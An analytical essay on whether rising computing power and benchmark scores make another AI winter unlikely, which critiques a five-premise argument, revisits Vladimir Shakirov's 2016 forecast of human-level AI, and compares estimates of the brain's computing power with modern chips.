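# Does the growth of computing power make an AI winter unlikely? Trend extrapolation and human-level benchmarks

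## The argument that no AI winter is near

An AI winter is a lasting fall in both funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it across the whole field. *AI winter*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's topic guide, dates the two major winters to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. These are the usual dates, though some accounts extend the second winter to 2000.

Funding has since returned in larger amounts than the field had ever seen, which raises the question of whether it could be withdrawn again. One popular answer is that it won't be, at least not soon, because computers have become far faster, AI programs now score about as well as people on many tests, both trends look likely to continue, and investors don't usually abandon a technology that keeps improving.

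In *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, Grunewald (2023) counts a fall of at least 50% in annual global AI investment as a winter and puts the chance of one by 2030 at 5%.

### Where the name came from

The term "AI winter" was already in use in 1984, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on the subject at its conference in Austin, Texas. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) prints the transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case, set five years ahead, which he said some people called the "AI Winter". In this scenario, the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Pentagon programme meant to produce self-driving vehicles among other things, collapses, and Japan's government gives up on its "fifth generation" computer project. Every start-up fails, the big companies lose interest, nobody can get money for anything connected with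 AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects.

Most accounts, including a footnote in *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, trace the phrase "AI winter" to nuclear winter, the cold and dark that smoke from burning cities would cause after a nuclear war. Popular retellings add that Roger Schank and John McDermott warned the panel's audience of a chain reaction, in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders. In the transcript, nuclear winter comes up only in a joke that somebody had asked Drew McDermott, of Yale, whether "AI winter" meant cutting off funding for nuclear weapons. The joke only works if people already associated the two phrases, so the usual derivation is probably right. Schank, also of Yale, spoke of "dark ages", but he mostly meant that researchers were leaving science to build products. John McDermott, of Carnegie-Mellon, gave no such warning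 and doubted that disappointed customers would cut off research money at all.

Drew McDermott did not think his worst case, or even a milder version of it, was very likely. Ron Ohlander, who spoke for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, expected some failures and a shakeout among companies, but thought government funding would hold and probably grow. By the usual dating, the second winter began three years later. Calm among well-placed insiders is therefore weak evidence that no winter is near, though this doesn't prove today's optimists wrong.

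### The terms

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.25. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does in a second. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (Shakirov, 2016) puts the Cray-1, the most powerful supercomputer of the first AI winter, at about 100 million FLOP/s. It puts a single graphics card of 2016 at about 7 trillion, which is 70,000 times as fast.

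Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, that is, to fit it to its data. A thousand chips that each do 100 trillion FLOP/s, running for ten days, come to about 8.6 × 10²² FLOP. FLOP/s is like a car's speed and training compute is like the distance driven. People confuse the two all the time. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey of forecasting methods from the research organisation RAND, at one point gloss training compute as operations *per second*. (Language models did most of the drafting of that survey, under human direction and checking.)

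A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score models. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), for example, is a large multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, and a model's score is the share of questions it gets right. A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same test. The term "human-level" is unclear unless the group is named. If driving instructors average 48 out of 50 on a theory test and learners average 35, a program that scores 40 does better than the average learner but worse than the average instructor.

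Exponential growth is growth by the same factor in each equal period. Sarma and colleagues report that the training compute of leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. A modest difference in the yearly rate quickly becomes a large difference in compute. A leading model five years from now would use 1,024 times as much compute as one today if growth were fourfold a year, and 7,776 times as much if it were sixfold.

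Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past data and extending it. One example uses the time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled roughly every seven months, with signs of a faster pace towards the end. If it starts at one hour and keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach two hours after seven months, four after fourteen and eight after twenty-one. This calculation doesn't account for why the doubling happens or what would stop it. As Sarma and colleagues point out, extrapolation assumes continuity, so it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

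### The five premises

The argument, laid out in full:

1. Computing power and test scores have risen steadily.
2. Both now stand near human level.
3. The curves will continue.
4. Earlier winters came when computers were far too weak for the job, which is no longer so.
5. Money follows capability.

Therefore an AI winter is unlikely in the near term.

Shakirov, Grunewald and Alexey Turchin, a writer on catastrophic risks whose work Shakirov credits as an inspiration, have all argued that no AI winter is near, though not all with this exact argument. The forecaster William Eden and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagree. Eden expects a winter, while Marcus doubts that the present methods can go much further.

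Premise 1 is the easiest to support. Training compute has grown, and scores on the MMLU benchmark have risen from about 44% for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to more than 86% for several leading models by 2024.

Premise 2 makes two comparisons with humans. The first compares computing power with the human brain, but estimates of what the brain computes differ by orders of magnitude depending on what people choose to measure. The second compares scores, and the result depends on the test. Human experts get about 90% on MMLU, and the models of 2024 were close to that. But Sarma and colleagues also describe a 2025 framework that splits general intelligence into ten domains, borrowed from the psychology of human cognition, and GPT-5 scored only 57% on it, with particular trouble in long-term memory. Neither comparison shows that AI is human-level in the full sense, which would mean doing nearly all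 intellectual work as well as people do.

Premise 3 extrapolates a trend, and objections to this method are older than the present boom. At the 1984 panel, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State complained that people looked at a few working systems and extrapolated "that all it takes is more of the same": 30,000 rules, 50,000 frames, faster machines. He was talking about expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, which did run into trouble. Extrapolation today has a much better record. Researchers have measured how the performance of neural networks improves with compute and data, and the pattern has held over several orders of magnitude, whereas nobody in 1984 had a similar curve for rules.

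Premise 4 responds to the objection that people said the same things before the last two winters. It holds that the computers of the time couldn't have done the work, whatever anyone promised, so those collapses tell us little about a world with today's hardware. This requires weak hardware to have caused the winters, or at least to have been a large part of the cause. The dates alone don't show that, because computers were far weaker than today's not only in 1974 and 1987 but also throughout the earlier booms. Even if weak hardware did cause those winters, something else might cause the next one.

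Premise 5 usually goes unstated, perhaps because it sounds like common sense. Shakirov expected that once machines translated almost as well as professionals, billions more would flow into the field. *The Prospect of an AI Winter* cites ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which reached 100 million monthly users within two months. Because of such demand, Grunewald expected many generative models to turn a profit within a year or two.

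### Why the conclusion needs premise 5

Premises 1 to 4 could all be true and an AI winter could still happen in the next ten years. The premises show only that AI will keep improving, while a winter is a decline in investment and public interest. Scores could keep rising while customers pay less for the models than it costs to train and run them. Investors could then lose patience, and annual investment could halve and stay there as the public moves on to something else, even though the models would be the best ever built.

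Some writers do use "winter" for a slump in the technology itself. Sarma and colleagues describe a winter as a dormant period in which research advances fall off, and they think another one is still plausible. Carchidi (2023), in *Are We Due for an AI Winter?*, means a slowdown or stagnation in AI development. With this definition, the argument no longer needs premise 5, but it becomes weaker, because "the curves will continue" and "there will be no winter" are then nearly the same claim, and premise 3 assumes what the argument is supposed to show.

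Schank had already described how premise 5 could fail. Large companies set up AI groups, the groups produce less than the companies had hoped, and executives complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense that they have spent millions and have had enough. He conceded that the technology might really work and the people might really be good, but that it might take more years than anyone expected. This concession is awkward for the argument because funding in Schank's story depends on how capability compares with what the funders were told to expect, and a field can improve every year and still fall short of its promises.

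John McDermott considered several possible disappointments: the systems might do less than hoped or take more skill to build, many projects might fail, and the finished systems might make mistakes. He could not see any of these leading to a loss of research funding. Customers with a helpful tool would be pleased with it, even if it fell short of their greatest hopes, and would be better informed. An audience member raised a possible counterexample, DARPA's five-year programme on speech understanding in the early 1970s, which people saw as a failure and which lost its support. Ohlander, who had not been there at the time, attributed this to politics, saying that people wanted to fund new things. If he was right, the case is no better for premise 5, because the programme then lost its funding for reasons that had little to do with what the systems could do.

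The best evidence that no AI winter is near is the scale of current spending. Sarma and colleagues put the AI infrastructure spending of the largest technology firms at more than $300 billion a year, compared with roughly $500 million over a decade for Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s boom. People do not usually spend that much on things they think are useless. But Sarma and colleagues also caution that the firms that invest the most make the boldest claims about what is coming, so the spending and the claims reinforce each other, and that a firm may invest mainly because it fears a rival will get there first. Investment has clearly followed gains in capability, but we can't tell from a boom what investors will do if capability rises more slowly than promised.

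The argument is also partly circular. Training compute has grown partly because companies have paid for bigger and bigger training runs. *What happens if we have another AI winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that the largest run of 2020 cost perhaps $3 million to $5 million, that the cost then rose by about two and a half orders of magnitude (a factor of about 316) in five years, and that another rise of that size would mean a $500 billion run in 2030. Extending the recent compute trend, as Premise 3 does, therefore assumes that funding will continue for several years, which is nearly the conclusion that no winter is near. This doesn't defeat the argument, because faster chips and better algorithms would improve capability even on a flat budget.

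### Why it does not need human-level AI

The argument often appears alongside forecasts of imminent human-level AI, but it doesn't depend on them. Premise 5 requires only enough useful progress to keep people paying, and a tool can be worth its price while remaining far below a person in most respects. Someone could therefore reject premise 2, put human-level AI fifty years away, and still hold that no winter is near. One man in the 1984 audience, from a Fortune 50 company with an AI group of four, said his group made no claim to be doing AI research. They would pick applications with some incremental value and would not "try for a home run", and he thought that steady demand of this kind would flatten the boom and bust cycle.

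The more people have spent on AI, the more progress is needed to justify the spending. A large company can justify employing four programmers with very little progress, but a $500 billion training run requires a great deal. This is why Kokotajlo expects "a bit of an AI winter" if AI has not brought some radical automation of the economy by the end of the decade. His figures show only that spending on training runs cannot keep growing at its recent pace, and spending that levels off at a very high figure is not a winter. A winter would also require investors to cut back sharply once the growth stopped, which they might well do if they had priced in the growth. But a business with paying customers can often keep going even if its investors are disappointed.

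## A 2016 forecast that made the argument in full

In the spring of 2016, Vladimir Shakirov, then at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, collected the best published results in language, vision, speech and game playing to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. His *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* contains all five premises, with numbers for most of them, and gives dates, so it is unusually easy to check ten years later.

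He thought human-level AI would probably kill everyone within a decade of its arrival, and wrote that it would be better to "take a dozen of AI winters" than run that risk.

### The curves he extended

His cleanest curve comes from ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs. A program gets five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five are wrong. The best error was 25.77% in 2011, and over the next four years it fell to 15.31%, 11.20%, 6.66% and 3.57%. It fell by an average of 39% a year, halving about every 17 months. By 2015 it was below the 5.1% reported for humans.

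For language, he used perplexity, which measures how well a program predicts the next word of a text. A perplexity of 24 means the program's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 24 equally likely words, so lower is better. The best result on a standard test of a billion words was 24.2.

Shakirov based his estimate of human perplexity on the work of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had people guess a text letter by letter and concluded that each character of English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information. Shakirov multiplied the unrounded lower bound, 0.648 bits, by 5.5 characters per word (4.5 letters and a space) to get 3.56 bits per word. Two to the power of 3.56 gives a perplexity of 11.8, which he loosened to "10 plus something". The same calculation with the upper bound gives about 142. Depending on which bound is right, the programs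 of 2016 were either well behind people or far ahead of them. Shakirov chose the bound that made people look best, and admitted that real human perplexity might be much higher.

He then extrapolated from two measurements. In one set of experiments, making the network four times as wide had cut perplexity from 38 to 27. He predicted less than 20 for a network four times wider again, less than 15 for one twice as wide as that, and well below 10 for several such networks combined and trained on ten billion words. If perplexity kept falling by the same proportion with each fourfold widening, the first two figures would be 19 and 16, so his second prediction was a little optimistic. He thought it quite probable that chatbots would write reasonable stories and answer with common sense before the end of 2016.

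Translation researchers use a score called BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and is based on how many short runs of words a translation shares with translations made by people. A network had scored 40.06 translating Chinese to English, and Shakirov gave the human score on the same test as 35.76. He took that figure from Och, Gildea and colleagues (2004), in *Syntax for Statistical Machine Translation*, the final report of a summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University. The network had scored only 33.2 with ordinary training, before its makers trained it to raise the evaluation score itself. A high score did not guarantee a good translation even in 2004, when Och and colleagues noted that the systems doing best in evaluations often made obvious grammatical errors. Shakirov seems to have had doubts too, since elsewhere in the review he wrote of translation on a par with professionals as something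 still to come.

| Test | Best program | Human figure | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-5 error | 3.57% | 5.1% | Program |
| Chinese to English, BLEU | 40.06 | 35.76 | Program |
| Speech, newspaper text read aloud, word error | 4.98% | 8.08% | Program |
| Speech, harder audiobook recordings, word error | 13.25% | 12.69% | People |
| Speech, European accents, word error | 17.55% | 12.76% | People |
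| Speech, background noise, word error | 21.79% | 11.84% | People |
| Predicting the next word, perplexity | 24.2 | 10 to 12 | People |

By his figures, programs led on three of these seven tests. He expected them to catch up in speech within the year, because their error rate on noisy speech had fallen from 67.94% to 21.79% in one year.

His oddest measure was age. Researchers had built a test of questions about pictures and asked people how old a child must be to answer each one. By those estimates, a child of three or four could answer 15.3% of the questions, and a child of eight could answer 55%. The researchers put their own program, which got 54.06% right, at 4.45 years old. To convert other scores to ages, Shakirov assumed that children do as well as adults (83.3%) on the questions within their reach and guess at the rest with a fixed rate of success. He chose the rate that put the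 first program at 4.45 and drew a straight line through ages four and eight. Two later programs, which got 57.6% and 60.4% right, were placed at 5.45 and 6.2 years, a rise of nearly two years in the ten months to March 2016.

The age scale is unreliable. It depends on a guessing rate of 46.86%, but the crude guessing programs in the original test scored 36.18% and 40.61%. Using 36.18% would raise the first program's age from 4.45 to 6.3 years. A program that matched the adults' score of 83.3% would be rated at only 12.5 years old. The ages show little more than that scores on this test were rising.

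### From 70% of the cortex to a date

Shakirov used the brain to generalise from separate tests to intelligence as a whole. He divided the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, by function rather than counting the brain's operations. He assigned about 15% each to low-level vision, recognising images and actions, detecting and tracking objects, and hearing and producing speech, and another 10% to learning from reward. He held that neural networks already performed these functions, which total about 70% of the cortex, at about human level.

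Of the other 30%, he assigned 10% to controlling movement. He didn't think this mattered much, because people born without arms or legs still develop normal intelligence. He thought only the last 20% was really missing: the areas for complex reasoning, complex language and complex tool use.

The cortex is about 3 mm thick and has a similar structure all over, so Shakirov saw no reason why the last part should be much harder than the rest. He based his timing on computer vision, where less than three years passed between the neural network AlexNet winning the ImageNet contest in 2012 and programs beating people at the same task. He expected the same gap between a 2015 neural chatbot, which had outdone an older chatbot called Cleverbot, and human-level reasoning, which would then arrive around the middle of 2018.

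The 70% is too high. Programs trailed people on three of his four speech tests, and sorting photographs into a fixed list of categories is only one of the many things people do with their visual cortex. His point about structure is better. If the same tissue can learn both to see and to reason, one general method of machine learning might learn both too, and progress since 2016 supports that idea. But his point doesn't tell us how long this would take. The three-year gap was a single case, from a field with a million labelled examples and an agreed score, and nobody had anything similar for reasoning. The 20% he left until last also includes most of the work that employers pay office workers to do.

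He expected money to help. The best papers of the time used a few dozen graphics cards at most. He estimated that a large country or company could buy 64,000 of them for half a billion dollars and train 2,000 researchers for another half billion, which would give each researcher 32 cards. This was one of his better guesses. The largest technology firms' yearly infrastructure spending, as reported by Sarma and colleagues, is more than 300 times his billion dollars.

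### Two forecasts that disagree

Shakirov concluded that the current rate of progress would "very probably" bring human-level AI in the next five or ten years (2021 to 2026). In another draft, he claimed only that there were many good arguments for those dates.

An appendix contains what he called his own prediction, a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the end of 2017, with a standard deviation of one year, as long as nobody placed major restrictions on AI research. He didn't explain how he arrived at it. A normal distribution puts 50% of the probability before its centre, 84.1% before the point one standard deviation later, and 97.7% before the point two standard deviations later. So the forecast implies:

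- a 15.9% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2016
- 50% by the end of 2017
- 84.1% by the end of 2018
- 97.7% by the end of 2019
- 99.87% by the end of 2020

This leaves about a 1 in 740 chance of an arrival after 2020, including the period from 2021 to 2026. Reading "in the next five or ten years" as a deadline could remove the contradiction, since an arrival in 2017 would then count. But somebody who is 97.7% sure of an arrival by a date less than four years away has little reason to mention ten years.

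Hardly anyone else was so confident. Shakirov himself quoted Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, whose forecast at the end of 2011 peaked at 2025 and had a mean of 2028. He also quoted the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who spoke of hundreds of years, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who refused to look more than five years ahead. Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, discusses a survey of experts conducted in 2016, the year of Shakirov's review. The experts' median date was about 2061, and Turchin interprets their answers as implying a chance of roughly 6% before 2022.

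Shakirov also never defined human-level AI, although the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had proposed defining it as a system able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy used their definition in a review of AI timelines from the same period. No system came close to meeting that definition by the end of 2019.

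Shakirov seems to have changed his mind quickly. According to Turchin, by 2017 he was giving a 70% chance of human-level AI within ten years. In 2018 he, Solovyeva and Dunin-Barkowski published a journal version, *Review of State-of-the-Art in Deep Learning Artificial Intelligence*. Its abstract still compared Shannon's estimate with the latest language models, but the stated aim was now to show what remained to be done.

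### His argument about a winter

Shakirov dealt with the chance of another winter in a short appendix. He took the usual dates for the two winters and listed the computers of each. During the first, a typical desktop machine managed less than a million FLOP/s. The Cray-1 supercomputer reached about 100 million, but it had only 8 megabytes of memory and its maker sold just 80 of them. For the second winter he gave the top supercomputers:

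| Years | Top supercomputer | Speed (billion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1989 | Cray Y-MP | 2 |
| 1990–1991 | Fujitsu VP2000 | 5 |
| 1992 | NEC SX-3/44 | 20 |
| 1993 | Thinking Machines CM-5/1024 | 60 |

He thought these numbers alone showed that the situation in those winters had been "totally different". He wrote that a winter now would be like +20 °C, which is better than an AI summer at +100 °C.

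The joke makes his conclusion hard to interpret. He didn't quite deny that a winter could come, but he claimed it would be mild because the computers would still be fast and the programs would still work. That may well be true, but good graphics cards would do little for researchers who lost their jobs, and his appendix on winters has nothing about funding or interest.

Shakirov's own table is also evidence against his argument, because it shows that computers improved faster during the second winter than during the boom before it. The speed of the top supercomputer rose thirtyfold between 1988 and 1993, from 2 billion to 60 billion FLOP/s, and all of that growth came during the winter. If growth in computing power prevented winters, AI should have done well in those years. The earlier rise in speed, from the Cray-1 to the Cray Y-MP, was only twentyfold, and it took at least the eight years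 from the end of the first winter to 1988, including the whole boom of the early 1980s.

One could reply that top supercomputers don't show how much computing power AI researchers had, but then the table can't support Shakirov's contrast between then and now either. Turchin argues that supercomputers are the wrong measure for recent years, when the growth of the top 500 levelled off while AI researchers, who mostly worked on smaller machines built for neural networks, had more power than ever. He also notes that AI budgets were small in the winter, so perhaps few AI researchers ever used a CM-5.

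The best reply is that the level of computing power matters rather than its growth, because a thirtyfold gain doesn't help if the result is still too slow. Shakirov's review contains figures that support this reply, though he didn't use them that way. He calculated that a network like AlexNet needs about 30 billion FLOP/s to process live video, and 82 billion to learn from it at the same speed. The fastest machine of 1993 could therefore have run the network but could not have trained it at that pace. He also calculated that four graphics cards of his day could process in about ten hours everything a child sees in 50 weeks of waking life. Going by speed alone, the CM-5 would have needed 24 weeks for the same job, and the Cray-1 about 276 years.

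So there is a good case that hardware was too weak for neural networks in both winters and powerful enough by 2016. If weak hardware helped to cause those winters, that cause was gone. But this reply no longer relies on the growth curves. Once computing power is high enough, it doesn't matter whether it keeps growing, so premises 1 and 3 are unnecessary. The argument then depends entirely on premises 4 and 5, that weak hardware caused the earlier winters and that money follows capability, and Shakirov's table is not evidence for either.

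### How the forecast turned out

Turchin revisited the ImageNet curve in the autumn of 2021. He had no obvious motive to be harsh, since he also argued that dangerous AI might come early, and he thanks Shakirov in his acknowledgements. He took error rates from a public leaderboard: 7.8% for 2015, 4.3% for 2016, 3.8% for 2017, 2.4% for 2018, 2% for 2019 and 1.2% for 2020. Nobody had set a better record in 2021. He concluded that the error had generally continued to halve, with a slowdown in the last year and a half.

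That is somewhat generous, because Turchin describes the original trend as a halving every year, while Shakirov's figures give 17 months and Turchin's own list gives about 22. Turchin's starting point is also more than twice the 3.57% that Shakirov reported for the same year. The leaderboard may list single networks, whereas Shakirov used the best combined entries. Shakirov mentions one network that had an error of 6.7% alone and 3.08% when combined with others. Elsewhere in the same article, Turchin gives another series, in which the error fell from 5% in 2015 to 1.5% by the end of 2017. If the correct starting point is Shakirov's 3.57% and the correct endpoint is 1.2%, the error took more than three years to halve.

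At Shakirov's rate, the error would have reached 0.3% in 2020. According to a report he cites, people had mislabelled the same share of ImageNet photographs, so labelling mistakes would soon have limited the trend. But his prediction that the error would soon fall below 2% came true, by 2017 or 2020 depending on the series.

Translation also kept improving. Shakirov listed a best BLEU score of 37.5 for English to French, and Turchin gives 46 for 2021, with professional translators above 50.

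The chatbots came later than forecast. No program in 2016 could write reasonable stories and answer with common sense, and Turchin considers GPT-3, in May 2020, the system that showed powerful general AI was possible. Shakirov still deserves some credit for arguing that a network that predicts words well enough would have to pick up logic and common sense. Language models have since made a lot of progress toward this.

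The appendix's date for human-level AI had proved wrong by the end of 2019. That forecast was conditional on governments not seriously restricting AI research, and none had. The range in the conclusion is harder to score, since it runs to 2026 and AI programs now do a good deal of what he listed as missing, but nobody has built human-level AI in the full sense. The curves mostly kept rising, though more slowly than he drew them. The step from the curves to human-level AI failed, and his only support for it was the division of the cortex and one three-year gap.

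No AI winter came either, so he was right about that. Ten years later, funding and interest are both far higher than in 2016.

That doesn't make Shakirov's reasons right. He expected money to keep flowing into AI because the field was about to reach human level. The field didn't reach it on his schedule, but the money came anyway. Turchin attributes part of the growth in budgets to an AI arms race, which requires only that governments and companies fear falling behind.

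The prediction of no winter was also likely to come true anyway. Of the 60 years from 1956, when the field got its name, to 2015, only 20 (1964 to 1973 and 1977 to 1986) were followed by a new winter within ten years. In any of the other 40, a forecast of ten years without a new winter would have been right, even if it used no trend extrapolation. The success of Shakirov's prediction is therefore weak evidence for his method. His date for human-level AI, which proved wrong, was a much harder test because almost nobody else expected it so soon.

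The missed date did no visible harm to funding. That is weak evidence that broken promises are harmless, because nobody had invested in AI based on Shakirov's appendix.

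## Computing power compared with the human brain

Shakirov compared machines with the brain by function and concluded that neural networks already did the work of about 70% of the cortex. A more common approach is to compare speeds, by estimating how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do what a brain does and then looking for a computer that fast.

Manufacturers publish the speed of their computers, but researchers have to estimate the brain's. The brain works with electrical pulses and chemicals rather than arithmetic on decimal numbers, so researchers have to decide which of its activities a computer would need to reproduce, and in how much detail.

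### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, because robot vision programs already did some of the retina's work. He took the retina to detect edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second. An instruction isn't quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference is small next to the other uncertainties.

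The estimate depends heavily on the factor of 100,000. Moravec also gave the retina about 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by neurons instead of volume would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000, for a total of 10¹².

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was equivalent to a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, or about 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about 1/30 of his brainpower to chess, so he counted the match as support. But nobody had measured how much of Kasparov's brainpower went into chess, and 1/300 would have sounded just as plausible.

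The retina also does more than detect edges and movement. It can anticipate motion and adapt to different lighting, for example.

### Counting synapses

The most thorough attempt at an estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, who consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, put the most weight on a count of the signals that pass between brain cells. It goes like this:

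1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses.
2. Each neuron sends out an electrical pulse, or spike, between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second.
3. A computer might need between 1 and 100 FLOP to work out the effect of each arriving spike, which comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
4. It also has to work out when each neuron fires. At 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, this comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s again.

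Carlsmith thought learning would probably fit within the same range, though he was less sure of this. He added nothing to his estimate for the brain's many other kinds of signal, such as slow chemical ones, because they are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes, or less clearly relevant to what people can do.

The true figure could be higher, since one very detailed network model of a single neuron's behaviour would imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The true figure could also be lower, because neurons are noisy and redundant, and a computer may not need to model each one. Carlsmith found the reasons for a lower figure more convincing.

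He then compared the count with other methods. Modern neural networks that predict how retinal cells fire use perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the same tissue. Scaling these up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Comparing the visual cortex with a program that classifies photographs gives 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That estimate relies on guesses about how much of the cortex does the same task, and Carlsmith called those guesses "very made-up".

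Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. With that much power, an ideal computer doing conventional arithmetic on 8-bit numbers could reach about 10²¹ FLOP/s. This is only a rough upper limit on the computing power needed to match a brain, because the brain may not work in the conventional way.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. These figures estimate how much computing power would be enough, not the minimum needed. He compares the problem to studying an old bridge to find out whether you have enough bricks to build another across the same river. You might learn that 100,000 bricks are enough without learning whether 50,000 would be too few.

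### Why the published range is so wide

Turchin uses a range of estimates of the brain's computing power, from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, collected by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting. A later version, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, widens the range to between 10¹² and 10²⁸ FLOP/s and warns that the project hasn't studied the question in detail.

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from people answering different questions. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating a particular brain would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a model of its spiking neurons, 10²² for one that includes the cells' electrical behaviour, and 10²⁵ for one that includes their chemistry. Moravec and Carlsmith estimated what it would take to do the same tasks as a brain. Simulating a pocket calculator atom by atom would need an enormous computer, but doing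 its sums needs only another pocket calculator. Their lower figures are the relevant ones for the argument about AI winters, since investors want the work done and don't care whether the machine copies the brain's neurons.

Turchin chose a cautious threshold of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s because he thought people who worry about dangerous AI should plan for the earliest plausible date rather than the middle one. The supercomputer Summit had already exceeded this threshold, with 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in ordinary arithmetic and 3 × 10¹⁸ in the less precise arithmetic that neural networks use.

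Turchin's principle calls for a threshold lower than 10¹⁶. He says he is taking the first 10% of the distribution, but 10¹⁶ is the bottom of what he describes as the median estimate, "roughly 1-30x10^16". That median looks very much like a figure AI Impacts got in another way. It estimated how fast signals travel around the brain's network, noted the ratio of FLOP/s to network speed in eight supercomputers, and assumed, without investigating, that the brain has the same ratio. Summit would also pass a lower threshold, so using one doesn't change Turchin's conclusion.

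### What the uncertainty costs in years

A range of twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) is about 40 doublings. If price-performance, the computing power that a fixed sum buys, doubles every 2.1 years, that takes about 84 years. Someone who accepts the lowest estimate would therefore expect affordable brain-level hardware about 84 years earlier than someone who accepts the highest. Carlsmith's range for spiking neurons, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, covers only about 13 doublings, or 28 years.

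The rate of improvement is also uncertain. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) estimates that the price of computing power falls tenfold every four years, which means price-performance doubles every 1.2 years. Turchin quotes Grace's slower 2017 estimate of a tenfold fall every 10 to 16 years.

| Range of estimates | Doublings | Years, doubling every 2.1 years | Years, tenfold every 4 years | Years, tenfold every 10–16 years |
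|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 13 | 28 | 16 | 40–64 |
| Twelve orders of magnitude | 40 | 84 | 48 | 120–192 |
| AI Impacts, 10¹² to 10²⁸ | 53 | 112 | 64 | 160–256 |

Grace (2015) estimated when the hardware for a brain simulation would cost no more than a person paid $100 an hour, using Sandberg and Bostrom's three levels of simulation. At 2015 prices, the hardware would cost about $100,000, $1 billion or $1 trillion an hour, depending on the level. If prices fell tenfold every four years, it would reach $100 an hour after 12, 28 or 40 years, between 2027 and 2055. At the slower rate from 2017, even the cheapest level would not reach that price until 2045 at the earliest.

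All these calculations assume a fixed budget. A company willing to spend a thousand times as much could reach the same computing power about ten doublings sooner.

### Today's hardware

In 2020 Carlsmith cited Nvidia's V100 chip, which did up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost about $10,000, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which did 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and cost about $1 billion. Nvidia's B200, a standard chip in AI data centres built since 2025, does about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. A cluster of 100,000 B200s, which the largest AI companies can now afford, has a peak speed of about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

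| Estimate of the brain | FLOP/s | B200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 1/20 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 1/2 |
| Turchin's threshold | 10¹⁶ | 5 |
| Carlsmith, top of the range from counting spikes | 10¹⁷ | 50 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 500 |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 500,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical behaviour | 10²² | 5 million |
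| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | 5 billion |

So one chip is probably fast enough to match a brain, and a large cluster exceeds all but the last three estimates here. If anything, the claim that hardware is near human level understates its raw speed.

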